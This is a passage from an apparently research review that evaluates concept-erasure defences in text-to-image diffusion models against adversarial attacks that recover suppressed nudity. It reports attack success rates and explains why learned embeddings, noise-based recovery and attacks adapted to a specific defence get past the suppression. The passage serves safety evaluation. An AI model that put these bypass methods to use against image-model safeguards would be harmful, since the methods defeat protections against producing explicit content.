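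Resistance to older text attacks does not guarantee resistance to newer ones, as ReLAPSe's high success rate against AdvUnlearn shows. Ready-made prompt lists, on which attack success rates are low, are also a lenient test. P4D's success rate against AdvUnlearn was 1.10% on the list that Farashah and colleagues used, but 19.72% in the tests of Yin and colleagues.

**Unseen attacks with other inputs.** Most adversarial training fails against learned embeddings. Concept Inversion overcame AdvUnlearn's suppression of nudity on 39.44% of prompts in the AdvUnlearn developers' own tests, 57.75% in those of Yin and colleagues and 76.76% in *TINA*. AdvUnlearn does include free vectors in its training, but its inner search for them runs for only 30 steps. Concept Inversion searches for much longer and uses several pictures of the concept, so it can find vectors that the shorter search misses.

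Zhang and colleagues suggest that such an embedding may supply the concept itself instead of recovering what the model had already learned. The result for STEREO makes this less likely for nudity, because an embedding that could supply the concept unaided should also have succeeded against STEREO, but it succeeded on only 5.63% of prompts.

STEREO shows the opposite pattern to the other methods in that comparison. It was trained on learned embeddings and resists them well, but UnlearnDiffAtk still succeeded on 30.99% of prompts, so Concept Inversion's search must have missed inputs that work. Each method is strongest against the kind of search it was trained on, as one would expect if training mainly covers the regions that search reaches. *TINA*'s recovery from starting noise got past both AdvUnlearn and STEREO because it bypasses the prompt.

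The main experiments on AdvUnlearn, S-GRACE and TEA do not include the most demanding test, which is an attack redesigned for the specific defence. UnlearnDiffAtk runs a new search against each suppressed model, so it adapts to the new weights, but its objective and starting point stay the same. Redesigning an attack can greatly increase its success. Concept Inversion worked against SLD and negative prompts only after Pham and colleagues adapted it to them.

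Semantic Surgery needs such a test most, because its 0.0% may be partly due to weak gradients that hinder the search. Its estimate $\hat{\rho}$ changes quickly near the threshold and hardly at all elsewhere. At a similarity 0.2 above the threshold, a small change in similarity affects the estimate about 5,500 times less than it does at the threshold. A gradient-based search would therefore get almost no signal that lowering the similarity could switch the subtraction off. This would resemble the information obfuscation that Chin and colleagues found with SLD.

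Most tests on newer models don't include even an ordinary fresh search for adversarial prompts. TEA's tests on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev used ready-made prompt lists, and S-GRACE's test of nudity suppression on SDXL used unmodified I2P prompts.
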